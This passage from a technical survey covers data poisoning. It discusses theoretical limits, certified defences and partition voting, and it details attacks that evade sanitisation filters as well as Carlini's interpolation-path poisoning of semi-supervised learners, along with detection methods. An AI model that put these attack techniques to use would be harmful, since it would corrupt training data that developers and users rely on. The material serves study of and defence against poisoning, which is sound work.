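Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that requests examples of each class one at a time. With probability $\beta$, an adversary supplies the example and may choose any input at all. The adversary knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. The learner must produce a classifier with an error below $\varepsilon$ on each class, whatever the distribution. For almost any family of rules, Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can do this unless

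$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A learner that must reach 90% accuracy can therefore tolerate a malicious share of at most about 9%.

The proof describes two worlds that produce identical data but require different answers. There are four possible inputs.

| Input | Correct label in world A | Correct label in world B |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | + | − |
| $v$ | + | + |
| $w$ | − | + |
| $x$ | − | − |

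In both worlds, $v$ makes up 90% of the genuine positive examples and $x$ makes up 90% of the genuine negative ones. The other 10% of each class is $u$ or $w$, depending on the world. Suppose the learner requests 1,100 positive examples and the adversary supplies 100 of them. In world A, the 1,000 honest examples are about 900 copies of $v$ and 100 of $u$, and the adversary adds 100 copies of $w$. In world B, the honest examples are about 900 copies of $v$ and 100 of $w$, and the adversary adds 100 copies of $u$. The learner receives the same mixture either way, and the adversary can do the same with the negative examples. Whatever label the learner gives $u$ is therefore wrong in one of the worlds, where it misclassifies 10% of a class.

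More data doesn't help, because the two streams match however long they run. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ examples, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the malicious share $\beta$ and the limit, so halving the distance can quadruple the amount of data required. Kearns and Li also showed that the limit is roughly the right size, since for finite families of rules a learner with unlimited computing time succeeds whenever $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$. Random errors do much less harm, and some families of rules remain learnable when any share of the labels below one half is flipped at random.

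In the malicious noise model, the adversary controls a randomly selected set of examples. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this with the nasty noise model, in which the adversary also picks the examples to corrupt. For efficient algorithms, they found that the result depends greatly on whether the learner must handle every distribution or only one fixed in advance.

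An attacker who adds 3 planted examples for every 100 clean ones controls 3/103 of the data, which is the limit for $\varepsilon = 3\%$. No learner can guarantee an error below 3% against that attacker on every distribution. The proof relies on a distribution in which the informative examples are as rare as the poison. Real datasets may be less vulnerable than that, but real learners may perform much worse than the best possible one.

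### Bounding the damage behind a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much harm any attacker could do to a classifier with a particular dataset and defence. Their defender removes outliers and then trains an SVM on the remaining data. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poisoned points equal in number to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean points.

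The defence combines two filters. The sphere filter removes any point too far from the centre of its labelled class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. Let $F$ be the set of points that pass both filters.

Finding the worst attack exactly means solving the same two-level problem that the gradient attack of the previous section could only climb locally. Steinhardt and colleagues replaced it with an easier problem that gives an upper bound. They used the loss on the clean training data as a stand-in for the test loss. They then added the loss on the poison, which can only raise the total because a loss is never negative. Finally, they let the attacker move second, after the defender has fixed the model $\theta$. This favours the attacker, so the result is still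 an upper bound, and it makes the attacker's choice simple: put all the poison at the one point in $F$ with the highest loss. The bound is

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

A program can find the bound by repeating two steps. It finds the point in $F$ with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the expression in brackets. The lowest value that expression reaches is the bound, and the points found along the way form an attack. For a convex loss, the gap between the bound and the training loss this attack causes shrinks as the program repeats the steps. If the gap is small, no other attack could push the training loss much higher.

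The bound holds only if the training loss is close to the test loss and the filter removes no clean points that matter. Computing it also requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare defences at the design stage, but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown origin.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised filter that knew the true class centres. They used the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs that a neural network had converted into 2,048 numbers each. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified upper bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. On IMDB film reviews, by contrast, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

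A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the digit classifier was still safe. With 30%, the attack raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. The planted points shift the estimated centre of their class, which rotates the slab until points far on the wrong side fall inside it.

### How planted points get past filters

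Even at 3% poison, an attacker can defeat many common filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five, each of which learned what counts as normal from the poisoned data and discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Two were versions of the sphere and slab. The others removed points that

- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
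- lay far from the few directions that capture most of the variation in the data, or
- lay far from their five nearest neighbours.

These last three filters are vulnerable to clusters of planted points. Each point in a cluster has close neighbours, however far the cluster is from the clean data. A cluster also affects the total training loss more than a lone outlier would, so the model fits it more closely and the loss on each of its points is lower.

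An attacker can cluster poisoned points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if some set of planted points makes a two-class SVM learn certain parameters, the same number of points stacked at two locations, one per class, can make it learn the same parameters. The proof requires the permitted region for each class to be convex, and it sometimes calls for fractional copies of a point. The attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that a defender can't remove them as exact duplicates.

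The sphere and slab filters are harder to manipulate this way, since 3% poison hardly moves the class centres. But the attacker can therefore calculate in advance which region the filters will accept and keep the poisoned points inside it.

Koh and colleagues gave three ways to choose the two locations. One is a gradient attack that puts the points back in the permitted region after each step. Another, much faster, starts by choosing a bad model for the defender to learn. The attacker obtains this decoy by training on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels. The decoy should make many errors on the test set but still fit the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise a small amount of poison could not make it the best fit overall. The attacker then looks for planted points that make the decoy optimal. As in the previous section, the pulls on the parameters must balance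 at the optimum:

$$g + \lambda\theta - \varepsilon_+ x_+ + \varepsilon_- x_- = 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the decoy, $g$ is the average gradient of the hinge loss on the clean data, $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength, and $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison at the locations $x_+$ and $x_-$. With the decoy fixed, the first two terms are constants, and the attacker no longer has to retrain the model at every step. On the Enron spam dataset, this attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes.

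The remaining attack adapts the 2017 bounding algorithm. It plants only points with a low loss under the decoy, which protects them from the loss filter. When the attack lacked that restriction, the filter held the Enron error to 10.0%.

The table gives the highest error that Koh and colleagues reported with 3% poison. In each case they ran the filters separately and counted only the damage the poison did against the most effective filter.

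| Dataset | Training examples | Clean error | Poisoned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

None of the earlier attacks tested could evade these filters, so a defender who had tested only against those attacks would have felt safe. The Enron error is also far above 3%, the minimum that Kearns and Li's argument gives for this much poison, so their argument doesn't rule out a much better defence for this dataset.

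Stronger regularisation generally made poisoning more damaging when the defender used the sphere filter. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit the planted points and the clean ones together, so its error on clean data rises. However, stronger regularisation sometimes made the loss filter more effective.

These attackers knew the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender switched to a different loss function or trained with a single pass over the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. The attackers also chose the labels of the emails they planted. These emails were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable message, so a person checking the data might notice them.

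### Why some datasets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks against undefended linear SVMs with 3% poison. The SVMs trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart withstood all four attacks, but those trained on spam data did not. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggested that the differences in robustness came from the data.

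They traced these differences to three quantities, all measured on the clean classifier's scores. The separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The size is the range of scores possible for a planted point that is still a permitted input, such as an image with valid pixel values.

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
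|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

When the classes are compact and far apart, few clean points lie near the boundary, so shifting it slightly changes few predictions. The size of the allowed input region also matters, because a planted point has more influence the further out it lies. In the six-point example of the previous section, the planted point had no effect until it passed position 4. Restricting inputs to positions between −3 and 3 would have protected that dataset from any single planted point.

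A classifier's error on clean data is a poor guide to its vulnerability to poisoning. The Adult classifier misclassifies more than a fifth of clean inputs, but poisoning raises its error only a little. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary cut the clean error to 0.2% but left the dataset as easy to poison as before.

Suya and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error that the best possible attack can cause. For the hinge loss it is

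$$\text{error} \le \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{size})$$

If the average scores of the classes are two units apart, the ratios in the table give a size of about 8.7 for MNIST 1–7 and 200 for Enron. With 3% poison, the second term is then about 0.29 for MNIST 1–7 and 6 for Enron. A bound above 1 is uninformative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for Enron, and the MNIST 1–7 figure is more than ten times the damage that the attacks did. The theorem explains why a smaller permitted region helps, but it can't be used to predict how much error an attack will cause.

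A filter helps by shrinking the region where poisoned points can lie. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, but the poisoned error fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18, so spam and legitimate email still overlapped heavily.

The table shows a correlation across seven datasets, two of which are versions of the same one. Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only on test points that the clean classifier got right. For Adult, ratios computed on all test points instead match the total error after poisoning, not the increase in error. As evidence of causation, they changed one factor at a time on MNIST 1–7 and found that vulnerability changed gradually with it.

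### Guarantees from a vote

The bounds so far concern average error, but a targeted attacker wants to change one prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave a guarantee for each input, and this guarantee also works for neural networks.

1. Divide the training set into $k$ groups with a hash function, which assigns each example to a group using only that example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after division by $k$.
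2. Train a separate network on each group. Fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same group always produces the same network.
3. Classify a new input by a vote among the $k$ networks. If there is a tie, choose the class that comes first in a fixed list.

Adding or deleting a training example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. One changed vote can shrink the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction is certain to survive

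$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival class would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, with 34 votes for dog, 12 for cat and 4 for other classes, and cat comes before dog in the list. The formula gives $(34 - 13)/2 = 10.5$, which rounds down to 10. If ten votes switch from dog to cat, dog still leads by 24 to 22. An eleventh switch makes it 23 each, and cat wins the tie. Replacing a training image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so the guarantee covers only five replacements. With 50 networks, even a unanimous vote cannot be guaranteed against more than 25 changes.

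Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With 50 groups, each network learned from about 1,000 images and was right 56% of the time, while the vote was right 70% of the time. For half of the test images, the prediction was correct and guaranteed to stay the same if up to nine training images, or 0.018% of the set, were added or deleted. Using more groups raises the highest possible guarantee but leaves each network with less data. With 250 groups, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the median guarantee fell to five changes. The method did much better on MNIST, where networks can learn well from fewer images. With 1,200 groups, the vote was 96% accurate and the median guarantee was 448 changes among 60,000 training images.

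The guarantees are larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn general features from all the images, without their labels, and use labels only from its own group. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, this version was 89% accurate and had a median guarantee of 392 flipped labels. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also change the images.

The vote also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this holds as long as the trigger would not fool a classifier trained without poisoned data.

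A guarantee against nine poisoned images out of 50,000 is weak, but a much stronger one may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a test input correctly, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If a learner needs 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for some input, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned images. Splitting the training set into 50 groups of 1,000 can guarantee a correct result with up to 25, which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. The conjecture remains unproven, and $n$ is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues say it can also overstate the power of an attacker who can only insert examples and wants to raise the overall error.

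### Exact certificates for wide networks

The vote's guarantee assumes that one planted example or flipped label can always change a network's vote. This is often too pessimistic, but correcting it requires knowing how many such changes each network can withstand. For very wide networks, the SVM equations from the previous section can give this number.

The neural tangent kernel connects neural networks to SVMs. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over random starting parameters. An infinitely wide network trained with a hinge-type loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel, so an exact certificate for the SVM is also exact for the network. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* uses this equivalence to certify networks against flipped labels. A companion paper,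 *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), covers attackers who alter the inputs, including those who plant backdoors.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues say the label certificate is practical only for training sets of a few hundred examples because computing it is NP-hard. Their own version scales to MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using the case where $C$ is small enough that the SVM becomes a weighted vote of the training labels. It also covers wide networks trained with a regression loss, which correspond to a different kernel method.

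Mohgaonkar and colleagues then combined these certificates with the partition vote. In the dog and cat example, the attacker has to change 11 votes, so the ordinary guarantee is 10 flipped labels. If changing any network's vote takes at least five flips, the attacker needs 55, and the guarantee rises to 54. In practice the number of flips varies from network to network, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the combination of vote changes that needs the fewest flips.

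Exact certificates weaken the case for dividing the data into very small groups. On CIFAR-10, ten groups with exact certificates had a median guarantee up to 26.5% higher than 1,000 groups. It can take many label flips to change the prediction of a network trained on 5,000 labels, and the ordinary guarantee doesn't account for this.

The main results apply to infinitely wide networks and to attackers who change only labels. The certificate is only approximate for a finite network, whose output differs from the SVM's by an amount that, with high probability, shrinks roughly as $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of the network's narrowest layer. Another method applies directly to finite networks by tracking the range of values each parameter could reach during training. However, these ranges widen so quickly, particularly with more than two classes, that the method may no longer guarantee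 anything after a few training steps.

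## A path of unlabelled images that spreads a false label

The attacks described so far plant labelled examples. Many image classifiers also train on unlabelled images, whose labels the model has to predict. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, steered these predictions by planting a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a correctly labelled picture into a chosen target picture. During training, the label spread from each image to the next. When the planted images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, the model gave the target that label in 67% of trials.

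### How a model labels its own training data

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. It suits problems where inputs are easy to collect but labels are hard to get, such as medical scans that only a doctor can interpret. The training loss combines the ordinary loss on the labelled examples with a loss on the unlabelled ones, which treats the model's current guess about each example, called a pseudo-label, as the true label.

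A model that trains on its own mistakes can reinforce them, so most methods use only confident guesses. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, described a simple version that handles each unlabelled image in three steps:

1. Flip or shift the image slightly, and compute the model's probability for each class.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, make that class the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image for now.
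3. Distort the image heavily, and train the model to give the pseudo-label for the distorted version.

For a batch of $n$ unlabelled images, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\max q_b \ge \tau]\;\bigl(-\log p(\hat{y}_b \mid \tilde{u}_b)\bigr)$$

where $q_b$ is the list of class probabilities for the slightly shifted image, $\hat{y}_b$ is the most probable class, $\tilde{u}_b$ is the distorted image and $\tau$ is the threshold of 0.95. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

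Early in training, few images reach the threshold, but more do as the model's confidence rises. With labels for 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, FixMatch classified 94.9% of test images correctly. With 40 labels, or four per class, it reached 88.6%. Carlini reports 96.4% for a similar network trained on all the labels.

Two slightly older methods choose the guesses differently. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA). UDA also has a threshold, set at 0.8 for CIFAR-10, but it trains on the probabilities of all the classes instead of a single class. It first "sharpens" these probabilities, making the most likely class even more likely.

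MixMatch (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) has no threshold. It averages the model's predictions for two slightly altered copies of the image, then sharpens the average by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52, or about 0.69 and 0.31. If the model learns this new target exactly and the process repeats, the leading probability rises to 0.84 and then 0.96, so a weak prediction can become a confident label without any new evidence.

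Xie and colleagues explain why a few labels can be enough. They treat each image as a point and link two images if a small alteration can turn one into the other. Training the model to give the same label to linked images spreads labels along these links, so one labelled image can supply the label for every image connected to it. Their proof assumes that no chain of links joins images from different classes. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) relies on a similar assumption, that each class is well connected internally and well separated from the others. An attacker who can add images can break that assumption by connecting two classes.

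### Bridges between clusters

Attacks on clustering used this idea first. A clustering program sorts unlabelled points into groups by similarity. In single-linkage clustering, the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members, and the program keeps merging the nearest groups until the remaining distances exceed a cut-off. Suppose two groups are 10 units apart and the cut-off is 6. If an attacker plants one point halfway between them, it is 5 units from each, so the program merges the two groups and the planted point into one.

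In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), Biggio, Pillai and colleagues credit the idea of such bridges to Dutrisac and Skillicorn and turn it into a search that considers only the midpoints of the shortest gaps between groups. On a toy dataset of 80 points in four groups, the clustering program found between 7 and 14 groups after they added 20 bridge points. The number probably rose because the program could choose a new cut-off after each addition. To separate two bridged groups again, it had to use a shorter cut-off, which broke up other groups.

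In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour. This time the cut-off came from separate data, and the groups did merge. Planted samples equal to 2% of the data reduced 40 groups to 5, and 5% left a single group. The attack did less damage on a newer malware collection. Malheur records each behaviour as present or absent, so an exact midpoint often doesn't exist, and some planted samples were too far from both groups to connect them.

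These attacks are indiscriminate and assume the attacker knows the data and the program completely. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) lists later versions against other clustering methods and presents an attack that doesn't require knowing the program. Carlini used a bridge for a targeted attack rather than an indiscriminate one.

### Building the path

In Carlini's attack, the victim collects unlabelled images from the internet, where anyone can upload them. The attacker wants the trained model to give a specific target image $x^*$ a chosen wrong label, and knows at least one image in the labelled set, the source image $x'$, that correctly has that label. The attacker can add unlabelled images but can't edit the labelled set.

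Suppose the source is a labelled photograph of a bird and the target is a photograph of a truck. If the attacker uploaded only the truck, the model would probably label it correctly, because the dataset contains many similar trucks. So the attacker also uploads blends of the two photographs, mixed pixel by pixel:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

The blend is the bird image at $\alpha = 0$, the truck image at $\alpha = 1$, and nine-tenths bird at $\alpha = 0.1$.

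The model learns the labelled bird early. The blend at $\alpha = 0.02$ looks almost the same, and a network usually gives similar predictions for similar images, especially when its training includes slightly altered copies. So the model also becomes more confident that this blend is a bird. Once its confidence passes the threshold, the blend becomes a training example with the pseudo-label "bird", which makes the model more confident that the next, nearly identical blend is a bird. This repeats along the path until the truck also gets the label "bird".

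To check this explanation, Carlini recorded the model's predictions for every planted image during one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10. At the start, the model gave each image about a 10% probability of being in the attacker's chosen class, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs, it classified the source correctly. The label then spread to the images along the path in order, and the target began to change class at about epoch 80. By the end of training, the model gave every planted image the attacker's label.

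In some other runs the false label stopped spreading partway, occasionally as far along as $\alpha = 0.9$. The model's labels stop changing after a certain point in training, and if the false label hasn't reached the target by then, the attack fails. Carlini had no explanation for why this happens only in some runs.

### Where the images go

An attacker with a limited number of images has to decide how closely to space them. For most of his experiments, Carlini drew the values of $\alpha$ at random with density $1.5 - \alpha$, which is three times as high at the source as at the target. This density already integrates to 1, and the share of images between the source and a given $\alpha$ is

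$$F(\alpha) = \int_0^\alpha (1.5 - t)\,dt = 1.5\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}$$

A poisoning rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 allows 50 images. Since $F(0.5) = 0.75 - 0.125 = 0.625$, about 31 of them fall in the first half of the path. The expected numbers by quarter are:

| Part of the path | Share | Images out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.25 | 34.4% | 17 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 28.1% | 14 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 21.9% | 11 |
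| 0.75 to 1 | 15.6% | 8 |

Carlini chose this density after testing eleven on FixMatch, with eight trials of each. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the chosen density succeeded in seven trials and even spacing in four. Two other densities show that the path can break where it has too few images. A density proportional to $(1-\alpha)^2$ never worked at this rate. It puts only 0.8% of the images, or less than half an image out of 50, in the last fifth of the path, and the label usually stopped spreading just short of the target. A density proportional to $\alpha$ puts only about three of the 50 images in the first quarter, and the label usually stopped spreading near the source. Whenever the label got past $\alpha = 0.25$, it reached the target.

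The choice of $1.5 - \alpha$ over its closest alternatives is less certain. The similar density $1 - \alpha$ succeeded in five of eight trials. If both had a true success rate of five in eight, each would still have about a one in seven chance of succeeding in at least seven of eight trials, and with eleven candidate densities, one could easily do so by chance. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, every density succeeded in at least six of eight trials, so spacing matters mainly when there are few poisoned images.

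### How often the attack worked

The main experiment used three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. SVHN has about 604,000 photographs of house numbers. STL-10 is the most realistic of the three because its 100,000 unlabelled images differ somewhat from its labelled ones. Carlini used 40 labels each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 for STL-10. For each setting, he ran eight trials with randomly chosen sources and targets. The table shows how many of the eight trials succeeded at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%.

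| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 7 |
| UDA | 5, 7, 8 | 5, 5, 6 | not run |
| FixMatch | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 8 |

Across all settings, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials when 0.1% of the unlabelled images were poisoned, 81% at 0.2% and 91% at 0.5%. The poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary test images as clean models. Carlini compares his rate of 0.1% with that of a leading clean-label attack on fully labelled data, which had to modify 1% of the training set to change one CIFAR-10 prediction.

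Each setting was tried only eight times because training was slow. One FixMatch run took 20 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10. Seven successes in eight trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. For MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poison, one published table reports four successes and another reports six. The combined figures of 67% and 91% are more reliable than any single cell because each rests on 64 trials.

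The results also suggest that the poisoned share of the dataset matters more than the number of poisoned images. At 0.1%, the attacker planted about 600 images in SVHN and 50 in CIFAR-10, but the attack worked about equally often, in 16 of 24 trials on SVHN and 17 of 24 on CIFAR-10. By contrast, the language-model backdoors in the opening section needed about 250 poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset. The share may matter here because FixMatch's standard settings fix the number of training steps, so each image is used less often in a larger dataset. If the pattern holds, an attacker would need to plant about 400,000 images in a web-scale dataset of 400 million.

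To find out whether some images are easier to attack than others, Carlini paired 40 sources with 40 targets and trained a separate model for each of the 1,600 combinations. To save time he used half of the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual number of epochs, which lowered the overall success rate to 51%. The target's true class made little difference, but attacks succeeded about 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat" and 25% of the time when it was "horse".

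Individual images varied even more. Some sources could poison almost any target, others hardly any, and some targets resisted nearly every source. Carlini could not explain the differences and could tell which sources would work only by training models. An attacker with enough computing power could do that in advance and would probably succeed more often than the trials did, since they paired images at random.

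Using more labelled data reduced the attack's success only in some cases. On CIFAR-10, with 0.1% of the unlabelled images poisoned, increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced successful attacks on MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, and on UDA from five to two. Attacks on FixMatch still succeeded seven times in eight, and none of the three methods became much safer on SVHN.

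### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini also tested four older methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels, 0.2% poison and ten models for each method. The attack rarely succeeded against the older methods, which reached roughly 60% accuracy, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. He concluded that more accurate methods are more vulnerable, so waiting for better ones may make the problem worse. His explanation is that better methods extract more information from the unlabelled data, whereas a method that barely spreads correct labels will not spread false ones either.

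The older methods differ from the newer ones in many ways besides accuracy. To control for this, Carlini lowered the accuracy of the three newer methods to between 70% and 80% by training a slightly smaller network for fewer steps. The attack then succeeded less often. But shorter training also gives the label less time to spread, and in the recorded run the label took 80 epochs to reach the target. The lower success rate may therefore be due to the shorter training rather than the lower accuracy.

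Carlini notes that he developed the attack mainly on the newer methods and may have unintentionally tuned it to them, although he thinks this unlikely for such a simple attack. He also limits the claim to comparisons between methods, because a particular model can become both more accurate and less vulnerable if it gets more labels and so has less to infer.

In the *FixMatch* paper, Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of 47.5% for MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. Carlini poisoned MixMatch in five of eight trials but never succeeded against Mean Teacher, one of the older methods, and he attributed that failure to Mean Teacher's error rate of about 50%. If his MixMatch models had an error rate similar to the one Sohn measured, accuracy alone can't explain both results.

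Mean Teacher on SVHN would better test whether accuracy makes a method vulnerable. With 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues found that its error was 3.6%, slightly below MixMatch's 4.0%, so if it does, the attack should work about equally well on both. But Carlini tested the older methods only on CIFAR-10. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the methods people were most likely to use in 2021 were easy to poison and the ones they had abandoned were not.

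### Attackers who know less, and paths that look natural

The basic attack requires the attacker to know one labelled image. Carlini first tried to avoid this requirement by starting the path from an arbitrary unlabelled image of the desired class. Both ends of the path got the same label, but it was often the label of a third class. This happened when the model, by chance, became confident about a blend in the middle of the path, and that blend's label spread in both directions.

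To prevent this, he linked several more pictures of the desired class to the source by separate paths, which made the source more likely to get its correct label. With 0.5% poison, the target received the desired label in 17 of 48 trials, and with 1% in 24 of 48. The target lost its correct label in every trial. An attacker who knows a labelled image therefore needs much less poison, but one who only wants the target misclassified can manage without knowing one.

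Blended photographs look odd, so a reviewer could throw them out without being able to label them. Even someone who can't read a medical scan can see when a picture isn't one. Carlini therefore built a more natural-looking path with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. Gradually changing the list for the source image into the list for the target gives a series of plausible pictures in between. The GAN couldn't reproduce the source and target exactly, so he added short pixel blends to close the gaps. The attack worked in nine of ten trials at a poisoning rate of 1%. The lowest rate in the main experiment was a tenth of that, or 50 images, and the result doesn't show how well a GAN path would work with so few.

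The attack can also exploit a model that continues training from an earlier version. An attacker who has the earlier version's parameters can search for an image that is very close to the target but that the model already gives the wrong label, which makes the path short. With 0.1% poison, this succeeded in eight of ten trials, and the model learned the false label very quickly.

Other changes didn't help:

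- Splitting the images among several paths to the same target was always worse than putting them all on one path.
- Adding random noise to the blends, so that no two were identical, made no difference in small amounts and did harm in larger ones. Exact duplicates are useful to the attacker because the model trains on them twice as often.
- Adding one correctly labelled planted image to the labelled set was no better than simply choosing a good source.
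- Several attempts to calculate the best spacing failed, because the effect of each image depends on which others are present. Removing images one at a time tended to end with a path that needed more images than an evenly spaced one.

### Finding the planted images

Inspecting every unlabelled image by hand would defeat the purpose of leaving them unlabelled, as Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*. Several general defences are also unsuitable. Retraining the finished model on clean data requires a large clean dataset, which users of semi-supervised learning rarely have. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any single example, protects against only a handful of planted images. Carlini instead looked for automatic ways to pick out a few suspicious images, which the developer could then check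 or delete.

Pixel blends are easy to find because they lie on a straight line between the source and the target. A program that looked for three images on one line found them in under ten minutes, but it would miss a GAN path, which isn't straight. A broader test groups images by their pixel distance, merging the closest groups first. The planted images are so similar that they formed the largest group, and deleting it stopped the attack. However, an attacker could shift the images slightly or change their colours, which puts them far apart in pixel distance but hardly changes how they look. Carlini expected any defence based on a fixed measure of distance to lead to an endless cycle of new attacks and new defences.

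His other defence looks at how predictions change during training. The prediction for a planted image depends mostly on its neighbours on the path, so it should repeat their changes shortly afterwards, whereas the prediction for an ordinary unlabelled image depends on many other images at once.

Let $f_i(u)$ be the model's list of class probabilities for image $u$ after epoch $i$, and let $\partial f_i(u) = f_{i+1}(u) - f_i(u)$ be the change over the next epoch. The history of an image from epoch $a$ to epoch $b$ is

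$$\mu_u^{(a,b)} = \bigl[\,\partial f_a(u),\; \partial f_{a+1}(u),\; \dots,\; \partial f_{b-1}(u),\; f_b(u)\,\bigr]$$

Over $K$ epochs, the influence of image $u$ on image $v$ is the squared distance between their histories, with $v$ read one epoch later:

$$\text{Influence}(u, v) = \bigl\lVert \mu_u^{(0,K-2)} - \mu_v^{(1,K-1)} \bigr\rVert^2$$

A low value indicates a strong influence, because it means that $v$ closely followed $u$ with a delay of one epoch. The measure is much cruder than the formal influence functions in the section on comparing gradients, and it detects only correlation.

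For example, take the probability of a single class for three images over four epochs.

| Image | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
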